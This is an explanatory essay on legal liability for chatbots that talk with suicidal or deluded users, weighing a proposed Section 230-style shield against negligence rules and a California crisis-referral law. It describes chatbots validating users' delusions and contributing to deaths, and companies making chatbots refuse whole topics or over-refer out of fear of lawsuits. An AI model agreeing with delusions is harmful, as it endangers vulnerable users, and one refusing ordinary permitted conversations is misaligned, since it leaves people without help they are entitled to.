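Lawsuits can give companies a reason to refuse conversations that would, on balance, save lives. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that talks openly with distressed users prevents ten deaths and contributes to two. Families may sue over the two, but nobody pays the company for the ten. If the chatbot refuses all these conversations, the company avoids the lawsuits, but eight more people die overall. Miers and Yeh therefore want a limited legal shield, modelled on Section 230, for companies that try to help. They would still let states stop chatbots from posing as licensed therapists.

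The numbers hold only if a company must pay for every death connected with its chatbot. In a negligence case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If OpenAI could have kept the ten benefits and prevented one of the two deaths at a reasonable cost, liability for that death would encourage it to do so. A liability shield could remove that incentive. Techdirt also overstates the California law, which requires a referral when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, not at every hint of distress. Still, a cautious company may do more than the law requires, so the worry about defensive behaviour is reasonable.

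A Techdirt reader replied that a physical product that occasionally persuaded people to kill themselves would soon be withdrawn from sale. But some medicines stay on sale despite fatal side effects because they save more people than they kill. Their makers have to test them and warn patients, and can be liable if they don't. That may be a better model for chatbots than either a ban or complete immunity from liability.

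The argument against liability is also weaker for delusions than for suicide. Frank discussion of suicidal thoughts can help someone, whereas few people benefit when a chatbot agrees that their family is poisoning them. Companies could make their chatbots less likely to validate such beliefs without losing many useful conversations, although a company worried about lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse to discuss religion or conspiracy theories at all. OpenAI's October 2025 update, which came about five weeks after the Raine family sued, aimed to improve replies to deluded users rather than simply cut them off.

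From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year. A rise could mean that the chatbots were recognising more emergencies, or that they were referring more people who were sad but not in crisis.
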